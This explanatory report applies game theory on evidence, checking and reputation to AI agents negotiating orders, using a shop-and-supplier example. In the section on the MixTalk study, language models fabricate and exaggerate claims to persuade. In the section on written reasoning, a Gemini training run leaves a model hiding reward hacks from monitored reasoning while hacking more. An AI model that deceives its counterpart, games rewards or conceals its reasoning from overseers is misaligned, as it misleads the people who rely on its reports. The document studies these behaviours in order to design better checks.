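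2. The shop's agent can work this out, so it takes silence to mean 20, 40 or 60 and orders 40. A supplier's agent with records of 60 now has to show them too.
3. Silence now means 20 or 40 and brings an order of 30, so the agent also shows records of 40.
4. Only a need of 20 is left, and silence gives it away.

This process is called unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that vague statements unravel in the same way. Suppose a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples and may print anything true on the label. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed seven. The buyer should also assume that a box with no label is empty.

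*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) finds the same for a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can report or conceal each piece but can't misreport it. The buyer's best strategy is to assume that anything missing is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls extreme scepticism. The salesman then does best by reporting everything.

Grossman deliberately chose conditions that favour concealment. The seller has no competitors, and its customers never come back or talk to each other, so the result doesn't depend on reputation or goodwill. The shop's agent doesn't need to know how biased the supplier is, only that the supplier wants a bigger order.

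A partially aligned supplier also gains from this. If it wants only 4 crates more than the shop needs, showing the records always leaves it 4 crates short of its ideal. Silence leaves it further off, because the shop takes silence to mean that it needs no crates. Both firms therefore get the same lower losses as if the supplier had reported the need exactly, which talk alone could not achieve.

The shop doesn't have to check the evidence before it orders. In Grossman's model, it is enough that someone can easily check the claim afterwards and that the seller guarantees it. If the seller won't guarantee a claim, the buyer can treat it as if the seller had said nothing. When quality is too hard to describe or check, the seller can insure the buyer against a failure that anyone can see. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can pay for breakdowns. A buyer who dislikes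 risk should be suspicious if the carmaker offers to pay for only some of them. The returns clause in the supplier's first contract served a similar purpose.

All this holds only if communication is free and the receiver knows that the sender has the evidence, as both articles state. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose research on ulcers would take a patient four years of medical school to understand. The doctor can quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can check it. AI agents can read long technical records much faster than a patient can, so this obstacle may matter less between them.

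### When the sender may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent sender may have no evidence. Suppose the supplier's agent has records with probability q and can't prove it when it has none. As in the cheap-talk model, the need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 means 100 crates, but this supplier always wants a bigger order.

The agent shows its records when the need is above some threshold t and hides them otherwise. The shop's agent therefore meets silence for two reasons. With probability 1 − q there are no records, and the need averages ½. With probability qt the agent is hiding them, and the need averages t/2. The best estimate after silence is

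[(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

At the threshold, showing and hiding must bring the same order, so this estimate has to equal t. Rearranging gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

If the agent holds records three weeks in four, q is 0.75 and t is ⅓, so the shop orders 33 crates whenever it sees no records. The agent shows no records in half of all weeks. In half of those weeks it has none, and the need averages 50 crates. In the other half it is hiding them, and the need averages about 17. The average need across all the weeks without records shown is therefore about 33 crates, which matches the shop's order.

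The same formula gives the other rows below. The last two columns compare how much of the shop's uncertainty disappears, measured by variance as before. These figures are calculations for this example, not published findings.

| Chance of holding records | Hides needs below, in crates | Silent weeks | Variance removed | Variance removed if the agent never hid anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 31% | 50% |
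| 75% | 33 | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 77% | 90% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 97% | 99% |

Even a small doubt about whether the evidence exists lets an agent hide a lot. In the last row, the agent is silent in 10 weeks out of 100. It has no records in only 1 of those weeks and is hiding something in the other 9. This hurts a supplier that really has no records in a week of high need. With q at 0.75, it gets an order of 33 when the shop needs 90, and nothing it says will increase the order.

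The shop learns much more from the records when the supplier is partially aligned. Suppose the supplier wants only 4 crates more than the need, holds records three weeks in four, and can either show them or stay silent. The shop then orders 49 crates after silence. The supplier hides its records only when the need is between 41 and 49, because only then does silence bring the order closer to its ideal. For example, if the need is 40, showing the records leaves the order 4 crates below the supplier's ideal, while hiding them would put it 5 above. The records remove 74.8% of the variance, out of a possible 75%, compared with 56% when the supplier always wanted more. So evidence works without shared interests, but when the sender doesn't always have it, how much the sender hides depends on how closely its interests match the receiver's.

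### The price of showing and checking

Showing records can also hurt the supplier, which may have to pay an auditor or reveal what other customers buy. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. Suppose the harm from showing the records equals the supplier's gain from 10 extra crates. If the supplier hides all needs below t, the shop's agent orders t/2 crates when it sees no records. Showing them is worthwhile only if the need exceeds t/2 by at least 10 crates, so t is 20. The shop's agent now knows that the records exist, but it can infer from silence only that the need is below 20.

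A supplier that always wants more is worse off for being able to show its records. As with talk, the shop's average order is 50 crates whatever the supplier shows, but showing its records in 80% of weeks costs the supplier the equivalent of 8 crates a week. It would gain by promising never to show them, but in a week when the need was 90 crates it would want to break the promise.

Checking also costs money. Under the supplier's second contract, a false claim of "80" when the need was 40 would, if believed, raise the supplier's payoff from 1 to 2. Suppose the shop's agent can check a claim of "80" at a cost of 0.3, and the supplier must pay a fine of 3 for a false claim. The supplier's agent would always lie if the shop never checked, but if the shop checked every claim, the agent would never lie and the shop would be wasting its money.

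In equilibrium, the supplier's agent randomly chooses when to lie and the shop's agent randomly chooses when to check. The supplier gains 1 from an unchecked lie and loses 3 from a checked one, so the shop has to check one claim in four to remove the incentive to lie. The shop gains 3 from exposing a lie, so if a check costs 0.3, checking breaks even when one claim in ten is false. That happens when the supplier's agent lies in one of every nine weeks of low need. Raising the fine to 6 would let the shop check only one claim in seven, but it wouldn't reduce lying, which in this game falls only when checks get cheaper.

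### Facts that any sender would keep back

Unravelling starts because a sender with good news wants to be told apart from senders with worse news. On some subjects, though, every sender would rather say nothing. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, give the example of a centrist incumbent who learns whether the country needs a left-wing or a right-wing government. Voters would keep the incumbent unless they learned the answer too, in which case they would elect the matching challenger.

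The standard theory allows an equilibrium in which the politician always loses office. That equilibrium requires a voter who hears nothing to be at least 90% sure of one particular answer, even though the politician has the same reason to keep quiet whichever answer is true. Gieczewski and Titova use a test that rules out such equilibria. An equilibrium fails if some group of senders could announce a joint departure from it that only they are able and willing to join, and all of them would gain once the receiver understood it correctly. In the example, only the equilibrium in which the politician stays silent passes.

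In another example, the sender's product has high or low quality and also has a trait, A or B. Whether the trait is A or B, the sender is harmed if the receiver learns it. A sender with a high-quality product gets −1 if it reveals both the quality and the trait, about 0.71 if all senders stay silent, and 1 if it reveals only the quality. The test selects the outcome in which the high-quality sender proves its product's quality but does not reveal the trait.

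This limits how suspicious a receiver should be. If the supplier's agent won't show how fresh its fruit is, the shop's agent can assume the worst. But any supplier might refuse to say what other shops pay, so the shop's agent learns nothing about the fruit from that refusal.

### Language models with claims that are only partly checkable

Most real dealings mix facts that the receiver can check with claims that it can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses a game called MixTalk to study how language models handle this mixture. The sender sees 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4, and half of them are checkable. It chooses which facts to mention and what to say about them, with a small penalty for each claim, and adds a short persuasive note. The receiver can check only 2 to 8 claims, depending on the version. Each check also carries a penalty, and some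 give unreliable answers. The receiver then estimates the score of every fact, including those the sender left out.

The receiver's score is its accuracy minus its spending on checks. The sender's goals partly overlap with the receiver's. On some facts the sender gains when the receiver's estimate is correct, and on others when the estimate is high. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses all its gains for that episode. Both agents know these rules, each other's goals, and which facts tend to go together.

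Mahmud and colleagues set the game in three kinds of business: job applications, medical insurance claims and used-car sales. A used-car buyer can check the service record, for example, but not how gently the last owner drove. Five models released in 2025 played both roles against one another, with 90 episodes for each pairing at each size. The results for the game with 12 facts were:

| Model | Score as sender | Score as receiver | Receiver's accuracy | Receiver's checking cost |
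|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders are generally worse receivers. Kimi was a strong sender and a weak receiver, and Gemini was the reverse. This rests on only five models, and one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, did poorly in both roles. The last two columns also suggest a narrower reading. The receivers were almost equally accurate at telling what was true, and each model's score is within 0.01 of its accuracy minus its checking cost, so the good receivers scored higher mainly because they had lower checking costs.

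With 12 facts, only the pairing of Kimi as sender and Gemini as receiver was stable, meaning that neither side would have gained by switching to another of the five models. With 24 facts, no pairing was stable. The best sender depended on the receiver and the best receiver depended on the sender, so if each side kept switching to its best reply to the other, the switching would never end. A firm choosing an agent for this kind of work could not pick a single best model without knowing which model the other side would use.

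The senders also had different habits. In the smaller game, Kimi stated nearly everything, inventing some checkable facts and inflating uncheckable ones. This worked less well in the larger game, with 24 facts, because receivers caught it more often. Grok fabricated about as much as Kimi, but receivers caught it far less often. Gemini mostly left things out and hardly tried to persuade, which made receivers more suspicious. GPT-4.1-mini also left out about half of the facts, weighted by importance, but its recorded level of misstatement was zero in both sizes of the game. Its average score as a sender was 0.46, against 0.52 for the two best, so selective honesty lowered its score only a little. That comparison isn't clean, though, because GPT-4.1-mini was also the only one of the five models that doesn't reason before answering. The instructions told every sender to persuade and to maximize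 its payoff, so the lies are evidence only of how the models behave under such instructions.

To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues replayed the game with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. In the first, claims were free and the receiver could check nothing. Grok invented and exaggerated much more than in the ordinary game. In the second, the receiver saw the true value of any fact the sender mentioned. Grok almost stopped fabricating and instead left out unfavourable facts. The receiver was most accurate with full checking, less accurate in the ordinary game, and least accurate with no checking, when it also doubted more true claims.

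This fits the theory, except that Grok left out bad facts, which would have gained it nothing if unravelling had worked. The costs of making claims may explain some of its silence, since Mahmud and colleagues mention removing them only from the version without checks. But the receivers' behaviour in the 24-fact tournament suggests another reason. Senders there left out half or more of what mattered, and the study measured how far each receiver marked down the missing facts from their usual average. For Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, the difference was between −0.02 and 0.00. They treated silence as average news, when unravelling requires them to treat it as bad news. Some of this may have been reasonable, because senders had no motive to hide bad news on the facts where they gained from accuracy. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin reported in 2021 that human receivers in laboratory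 games were also not suspicious enough of senders who showed them nothing.

Mahmud and colleagues then tried to improve a receiver without retraining it. For each episode, they found the receiver that had done best against that sender, and kept the episodes in which the sender had also done well. They calculated how often these receivers had checked each kind of claim and how much they had spent, and put the figures into Grok's instructions as a short playbook, with a spending limit 25% above the best receivers' average. Grok's score as a receiver rose by 0.8% with 12 facts and 6.5% with 24. Against the sender that was hardest for Grok, its shortfall relative to the best receiver in the tournament shrank by 5% and 24%, respectively.

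Nearly all of the gain came from cutting spending, by up to 19%, with no loss of accuracy. The test reused the senders' original messages, so the senders could not adapt. A sender with access to the playbook could lie about the facts that Grok had learned not to check.

### What agents can prove to each other

Unravelling requires evidence that the sender can't forge, and software can forge most kinds of evidence. A supplier's agent could write a convincing set of sales records in seconds. Several techniques make forgery much harder, but each certifies only something specific.

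The simplest evidence of this kind is a digital signature. If the company that runs the shops' tills signs each week's sales figures, the supplier's agent can pass them on, and the shop's agent can confirm who signed them and that nobody has changed them since. The signature doesn't show that the figures were right to begin with. If the supplier signs its own records, the signature proves only that the supplier stands by them, which may help in a later dispute but does little to show that they are true.

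Hardware attestation certifies what is running on a machine. A processor with a protected area measures the program it has loaded and signs the result with a key built in by its manufacturer. The supplier could use this to prove that its agent is a particular model and, if the measurement covers them, that it has particular instructions. If the supplier also published those instructions, the shop could check whether they told the agent to push for large orders. The shop would still have to trust the manufacturer, and it would not know how the model behaves under those instructions or what the supplier might tell the agent during the conversation.

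A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its data. The supplier's agent could prove that signed sales figures from 30 shops produce a forecast of 80 crates, and the shop's agent would never see another shop's figures. This removes one of the main drawbacks of disclosure, the loss of confidential information. But a correctly calculated forecast will still be wrong if the figures are wrong or the forecasting method is poor. These proofs also usually take far more computing than the calculation itself, so they suit a sum or a simple forecast better than a whole conversation by a large language model.

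Agents can also let each other read their code. AISI suggests that an AI which shares some of its code or reasoning may be able to make more credible commitments than people can. It points to open-source game theory, which studies players that can see each other's programs. In a simple example from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 article in this field, two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each cooperates only if the other's text is identical to its own. Each program's commitment to cooperate is credible because the other can read it. Neither owner gains by submitting a different program, since the other program would then defect.

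This works for short programs that follow written rules. The code that runs a language model is readable, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can yet read as a set of rules. An owner might also show one program and run another, so readable code still needs attestation.

None of these methods proves that the sender has shown everything. This matters more for AI agents than for people, because an agent can produce genuine evidence in bulk and choose from it. Suppose the supplier's agent runs an unbiased forecast 20 times, with random errors of typically 5 crates, and shows only the highest result. The signature is valid and the calculation is correct, but the forecast it shows is on average about 9 crates too high. The shop's agent can prevent this by asking for a record of every run, or by having the supplier commit in advance to a single run.

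The same idea solves Dye's problem. If the till company issues a numbered report every Monday, the shop's agent knows that this week's report exists even if it can't read it. The supplier's agent can no longer pretend to have no report, so the shop's agent can again treat silence as a sign of bad news. An owner that wants its agent to be believed may therefore gain more from a fixed schedule of reports from an outside source than from a stronger proof about any one report.

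### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The supplier's agent could offer this text to the shop as a sign of good faith, since it might show whether the agent had decided to pad the order. Recent evidence from Google suggests that this kind of text is informative only while nobody rewards the model for how its reasoning reads.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking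 in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused its silence in the penalized run. The run was small and did not feed into any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But the direction of the effect fits the theory of cheap talk, because once the text affects the reward, it becomes another message that the sender can freely change.

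A trading partner can create the same pressure without meaning to. If the shop's agent cuts its order whenever it finds an admission of padding, and the supplier trains its agent on the results of past negotiations, the supplier's agent will tend to stop writing such admissions but may well keep padding. Attestation would not help, because it can prove that a model produced a text but not that the text gives the real reason for the model's decision.

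Models can also control what they write to some extent. Cheng notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not exist yet. Some reasoning may never be written down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. An admission of padding in an agent's reasoning is still worth taking seriously, because the agent has little reason to invent one. Reasoning without such an admission is much weaker evidence that the order is honest.

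## Third view: future dealings keep agents honest

A shop that can't check a report before ordering can often check it afterwards. If the supplier's agent predicts that the shop will need 80 crates and customers buy only 50, the other 30 rot in the storeroom. The shop learns this too late to change this week's order, but its agent may treat next week's report differently, and the supplier's agent can take that into account when deciding what to say.

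### What a lie gains and what it costs

Suppose the firms deal every week, with a new need each time, and the shop always learns the true need after ordering. The payoffs are the same squared losses as before. The shop's agent believes every report until it catches a false one, and ignores the supplier's agent from then on. The calculation below is for this example and is not a published result.

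An honest report brings an order b below the supplier's ideal, which costs the supplier b² a week. A lie can close that gap, so it gains at most b², once. Afterwards the shop orders 50 crates every week. Those orders are no smaller on average than before, but they no longer follow the need, and this costs the supplier an extra 1/12 a week, the variance of the need. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the agent gives to next week relative to this week. The following weeks count for δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

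b² ≤ (1/12) × δ/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ 12b² / (1 + 12b²)

| Bias, in crates | Gain from one lie, in squared crates | Weekly cost of lost trust | δ needed for exact honesty | Variance removed by a single message without a future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 833 | 0.02 | 84% |
| 10 | 100 | 833 | 0.11 | 63% |
| 25 | 625 | 833 | 0.43 | none |
| 50 | 2,500 | 833 | 0.75 | none |

If neither firm minds waiting, δ is the chance that they will deal again. With a bias of 25 crates, a message in a one-time deal can't convey any information, but a 43% chance of another order can sustain exact, truthful reports.

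An unusually important order can still tempt the agent to lie. When δ is 0.9, the supplier's future losses from distrust total 9 × 833, or about 7,500 squared crates. Lying benefits the agent at a bias of 25 if a single order matters more than 12 times as much as usual, as a Christmas order might, but at a bias of 4 the order would have to matter nearly 470 times as much.

A known end date makes honesty harder to sustain. At a bias of 25 or more, the shop's agent will believe nothing in the last week, so the supplier's agent has no trust to lose by lying the week before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first. With a bias of 4, the agents could still use four intervals in the last week, and the shop's agent can threaten to ignore those reports after an earlier lie. The supplier would then lose about 701, compared with a gain of 16 from lying, so its agent can be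 exactly honest in every week but the last.

The shop's agent learns nothing new from the lie, because it knew the supplier's motives from the start. It stops listening only because the two agents are playing an equilibrium in which it stops listening after a lie. They could equally well have played a babbling equilibrium from the first week, in which messages carry no information and are ignored.

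### Friends and enemies

The receiver does learn something from a lie if it was unsure what kind of sender it faced. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a receiver that must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender may be a friend, which wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, which wants the opposite. Game theorists call a lasting hidden trait like this the sender's type, and the receiver's belief about it is the sender's reputation. The sender builds a reputation by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so an enemy has a reason to act like a friend for a while. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) summarizes Sobel as showing that partnerships last until someone exploits the trust for gain.

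A small example, again calculated for this report, shows when that happens. A shop consults an outside forecasting agent for two weeks. Each week the shop needs either 40 or 80 crates, with equal probability, and can order any amount from 40 to 80. Its loss is scaled to equal 1 when it orders 80 but needs 40, or the reverse. Without information, it orders 60 and loses 0.25. The shop is 90% sure that the agent is a friend. An enemy would gain whatever the shop loses.

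Suppose the shop expects even an enemy to be honest in the first week, and so follows the report exactly. An enemy that lies in the first week gains 1 but exposes itself, so the shop ignores it in the second week and loses 0.25. An enemy that tells the truth in the first week keeps its reputation. When it lies in the second week, the shop moves its order nine-tenths of the way to the wrong end and loses 0.81. Waiting gives up 1 in the first week for an extra 0.56 in the second, so the enemy waits only if the second order matters at least 1.8 times as much as the first. If both orders matter equally, it lies in the first week.

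How much an honest first report reveals about the agent therefore depends on the relative importance of the two orders. If the second order is far more important, an enemy would also report honestly on the first, so the shop's trust stays at 90%. An honest first report proves that the agent is a friend if the orders matter equally. When a big order is coming, the shop's agent should give little weight to a long run of accurate reports on small orders as evidence that it is dealing with a friend.

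The first detected lie destroys the reputation, because a friend would never have sent it and the shop has no use for an enemy's reports. Under less extreme assumptions, the damage is smaller. If the shop finds that a supplier's agent has a bias of 4 crates, the agent could still credibly name one of four intervals next week. When the sender's own information is noisy, a false report might be an honest error. Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to this case and found that dishonest insiders can manipulate markets repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

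Doubt about the sender's type also helps with the problem of a known end date. Salonen and Wiberg adapt an example from David Kreps and Robert Wilson in which a board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A second candidate is worth 1 if they follow the policy the board wants and 0 otherwise. The board thinks this candidate has a one in three chance of preferring that policy. If it were filling the post for a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate.

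With five terms, the board appoints the riskier candidate for the first four. Even a candidate who dislikes the board's policy follows it for three terms, follows it with probability one half in the fourth, and abandons it in the fifth if still in office. One departure from the policy ends the board's trust. A board that faces such a candidate averages 3.875 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. It would do worse if it knew from the start that the candidate disliked its policy, because the candidate would then have no reputation to protect.

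The same pattern of restraint followed by exploitation occurs in other settings. In a model by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a spy delays acting on secret information to appear ignorant, so that the target acts more openly.

The temptation depends on the stakes, so the parties can try to control it by choosing them. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) applies this idea when the receiver has the hidden bias. The need is again at one end of a scale or the other, and the sender keeps telling the truth as long as the receiver acts as an unbiased receiver would. A receiver with bias b that acts this way loses b² times the importance of the current decision, but keeps information worth ¼ times the importance of the next one. The loss and the gain are equal when each decision is 4b² times as important as the last.

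If the bias is as large as the whole scale, each decision should matter four times as much as the one before, so the first of five would carry only 1/341 of the total weight. If the bias is less than half the scale, the stakes should shrink over time instead. Starting with small orders is a sensible precaution with a partner that might want something very different, but it is less useful with one known to be nearly aligned.

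### Honest agents that hide the truth

Concern for reputation can also make an honest agent lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. Saying so would make the policy maker suspect racism and discount the scientist's advice on everything else. A scientist who cares enough about future policy may therefore recommend affirmative action. The policy maker can foresee this and so learns nothing from the recommendation.

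In the shop's case, suppose the supplier's agent is equally likely to be aligned, wanting exactly what the shop wants, or a pusher that always wants a bigger order. The need is low or high with equal probability, and the agent's forecast is right three times in four. Aligned agents report their forecasts and pushers always say "high". After the shop learns the true need, Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

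| Report | Actual need | Chance that the agent is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| (before any report) | | 50% |
| "Low" | low or high | 100% |
| "High" | high | 43% |
| "High" | low | 20% |

An aligned agent loses trust when it correctly reports a high need and gains trust when it wrongly reports a low one. Suppose there are only two weeks, and pushers care equally about both. An aligned agent whose forecast is "high" then does better to say "low" if next week's order matters to it more than about 12 times as much as this week's.

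Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough relative to the first, the shop learns nothing from the agent's advice on the first. An aligned agent wants a good reputation only so that the shop will follow its advice, and it protects that reputation by saying "low". The more often aligned agents do this, the more suspicious "high" becomes and the less the shop learns from "low". Eventually even a pusher gains nothing by saying "high".

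As described earlier, Morgan and Stocken found that a receiver discounts high reports even from an aligned sender. Morris shows that an aligned sender may stop sending high reports if the two will deal with each other again.

This depends on the shop knowing in which direction a bad agent would lie. In Sobel's model, an enemy wants the shop to order the wrong amount rather than the largest amount, so neither report looks suspicious in itself and a friend can safely be honest. An agent can also stay honest if its information is perfect, or if it can later prove what it saw. For example, a supplier could have its agent log a signed forecast each week that the shop can open afterwards. The shop could then tell whether a wrong forecast of "high" was honest or invented.

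Keeping a record of past reports restrains pushers and helps the shop recognize them, but it may also stop aligned agents from saying what they know. Morris finds that either effect can be larger. If the current decision matters more to the shop than the next one, aligned agents can be honest and the record helps the shop.

People seem to hold back self-serving advice to protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an experiment in which a leader privately learned how profitable a joint investment would be and advised followers whether to join. Investing was often better for the leader than for the followers. To stay credible, leaders refrained from advising followers to invest in cases where doing so might have made the leaders money.

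### How much honesty a reputation buys

Most senders' interests align only partly with the receiver's, and senders may differ in how much they dislike lying. In *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, Pei (2023) studies a patient sender that meets a new receiver each period. Each receiver can see all past recommendations and what turned out to be true. The sender incurs a fixed cost whenever it makes a false recommendation, but receivers don't know how large that cost is.

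Suppose shops should place a large order in only 30% of weeks, and a shop gains as much from a justified large order as it loses from an unjustified one. The supplier earns 1 from every large order and loses c, which is less than 1, for each false recommendation. If the shops knew c, the supplier could average no more than 0.3 a week, however patient it was. To lie only some of the time, its agent must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth in weeks of low need, so it can't average more than an agent that always tells the truth in those weeks.

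The supplier would do better if it could bind its agent to a reporting rule in advance. The agent would recommend a large order in every week of high need and in three-sevenths of the other weeks, or 60% of all weeks. Half of those recommendations would be false, and the shops would be only just willing to follow them. The supplier would average 0.6 minus 0.3c.

Pei shows that uncertainty about c can bring a patient sender close to that payoff. The type with the highest lying cost is trusted most, so every other type gains by imitating it. Building that reputation takes time, but a patient sender gives those early periods little weight. The type with the highest lying cost has no more trusted type to imitate, and its average payoff never exceeds 0.3. Every type's best payoff approaches what it could have got by binding itself as the highest possible lying cost approaches 1, which is the gain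 from a large order.

This benefits suppliers but not shops, which in the limiting case do no better by following the recommendations than by ignoring them. The prospect of future dealings makes the agent only as honest as it must be for shops to keep listening.

The presence of agents that would never lie can change this. When senders can only make recommendations, other scrupulous types can secure the payoff from full honesty by imitating these agents. Less scrupulous agents then can't lie and still pass for scrupulous ones, which limits their gains. Pei calls the main result a proof of concept, since such equilibria are very hard to construct in more general games.

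In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) look more closely at how such a sender behaves over time. They combine proofs with computer calculations for a sender that may imitate a type that lies at a fixed rate. At most levels of reputation, the sender sometimes tells an inconvenient truth to build trust and sometimes lies. With rare exceptions, it becomes less truthful as its reputation improves. When its reputation is very high, it lies whenever lying is useful, and the receiver still follows its advice. Mathevet and colleagues mention Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as a possible example. A strategic agent has the least to gain from further honesty when its record is spotless, even though that record is good evidence about its past behavior.

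### When the truth never comes out

All these arguments assume the receiver eventually learns the truth. A shop that orders 40 crates and sells out by Thursday doesn't learn whether it could have sold 80, but it can still count the messages. If the need is high in half of all weeks and the supplier's agent reports "high" in nine weeks out of ten, the shop's agent can tell that many of those reports were false, though not which ones.

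Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, turn this into a quota. In their example, translated to the shop, the need is low or high with equal probability and the supplier always prefers a large order. Taking one of the values they allow, the supplier's payoffs are:

| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Need is high | 2 | 1 |
| Need is low | 2 | 1.5 |

In a single week, the supplier's agent would always say "high", so the shop's agent would ignore the report and place a large order, its best choice without information. Over many weeks, the shop's agent instead divides time into long blocks and allows equal numbers of large and small orders in each. It follows the reports until one kind of order has used up its quota, then places the other kind for the rest of the block.

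The supplier's agent can no longer increase the number of large orders and can only choose when they come. A large order adds 1 in a week of high need and 0.5 in a week of low need, so the agent does best to use its "high" reports when the need is high. The firms agree about which weeks should have large orders, even though they disagree about how many there should be.

In a block of 20 weeks, chance makes the number of high-need weeks differ from 10 by nearly 2 on average, and the quota then forces some wrong orders. In a block of 1,000 weeks, the average difference is about 13, or 1.3% of the block. Longer blocks therefore force a smaller share of wrong orders, but both sides have to be patient enough not to care much where in a block the large orders fall.

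The shop's average payoff rises from 1 to nearly 1.5. The supplier's falls from 2 to about 1.75, so the supplier would have preferred a shop that ignored its agent. The shop also has to keep to the quota. If it doesn't, the supplier's agent can punish it by no longer giving useful reports.

Quotas work even better with the squared losses used earlier. A quota that makes the reports match the known spread of needs keeps the average order equal to the average need. The supplier's loss is then again the shop's loss plus b², so its agent can reduce the supplier's loss only by reducing the shop's. A patient supplier therefore has the same reason to be honest whatever the size of its bias, whether it wants 4 crates too many or 50.

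The quota requires the shop to know how often each level of need occurs. If demand rises permanently, an honest agent will run out of "high" reports before the block ends. The shop's agent can't easily tell whether the market has improved or the supplier has become less honest.

Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, assumes that the sender doesn't see what the receiver does, as when a doctor never finds out whether a patient took the medicine. The sender therefore can't reward or punish the receiver, but the receiver can still count messages. Jain shows that quotas partly restore the sender's power to commit. A sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the facts can do as well as if it had committed in advance to its best reporting rule. When the facts are related from one period to the next, the receiver may also be able to detect some false reports that have the right frequencies.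 For example, if weeks of high need tend to come in runs, invented reports may have too few runs.

Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) had earlier found that repetition without feedback gives such a sender no advantage. They define equilibrium differently from Jain. Near the end of a block, the quota may require the shop to place a small order even though it believes a report of high need. Since the supplier won't see the order, the shop loses nothing by ignoring the quota. Kuvalekar and colleagues require each choice to be exactly optimal, which rules out such a quota, while Jain allows small departures from the optimum. A shop could avoid this problem by writing the quota into its agent's instructions, provided that it doesn't change them and the supplier believes it won't.

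Quotas also have the same weakness as a seller's comparison between two goods, in that they give a firm incentive to report honestly only to senders that share some of the receiver's interests. A supplier that cares only about the number of large orders doesn't mind when they come, so a small private advantage to getting them in particular weeks, such as spare room on a lorry, would be enough to make its agent's reports misleading.

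### What an AI agent needs to have a reputation

Economists developed these theories for people and firms. Salonen and Wiberg cite four conditions from Robert Wilson: there are several players, one has lasting private information, that player acts several times, and it can't commit to its actions in advance. AI agents deal with each other often enough, but it is less clear that the same agent returns each time with the same traits.

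An agent also has to give weight to the future. If the supplier tells its agent to get the largest possible order this week, and the agent follows that instruction literally, the agent's discount factor is zero, however patient the supplier is. The supplier has to instruct or train the agent to value being trusted next week.

If a supplier's agent can drop its name after a lie and return under a new one that the shop fully trusts, it loses nothing by lying. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when new names are easy to get, it is necessary to distrust newcomers. In the example with δ at 0.9 and a bias of 25 crates, the shop's agent would have to ignore each new name for one week to remove the gain from a lie, or for four weeks if the bias were 50. This also hurts honest newcomers, since both firms lose 833 squared crates for each ignored week. A registered identity tied to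 the supplier itself would avoid this loss, which is the main attraction of the unique identifiers that Hammond and colleagues discuss.

A language model remembers nothing between conversations unless someone stores a record and gives it to the model. Without a record, the shop's agent is in effect a new receiver every week. The record doesn't have to be complete. At a bias of 25 crates and a δ of 0.9, detecting and recording one lie in 12 is enough to keep the supplier's agent honest. A quota requires only a running count of each kind of message.

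**Shared records.** Many buyers meet a given seller only once. *Giving Gossips Their Due* gives the example of a wedding caterer, who may not expect to serve the same customer again but has reason to do good work because others in the community may learn about it. The paper also cites Chrysanthos Dellarocas's finding that on a site like eBay, a simple statistic of a seller's recent behaviour can be enough to achieve the best attainable result.

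Suppose 20 shops each buy from the supplier once a year, at different times, and the agent gives next year a weight of 0.3. If each shop relies on its own experience, that weight is too low to keep the agent honest at a bias of 25. If the shops share a record, the next deal that depends on the supplier's reputation is weeks away, and the agent gives it a weight of about 0.94.

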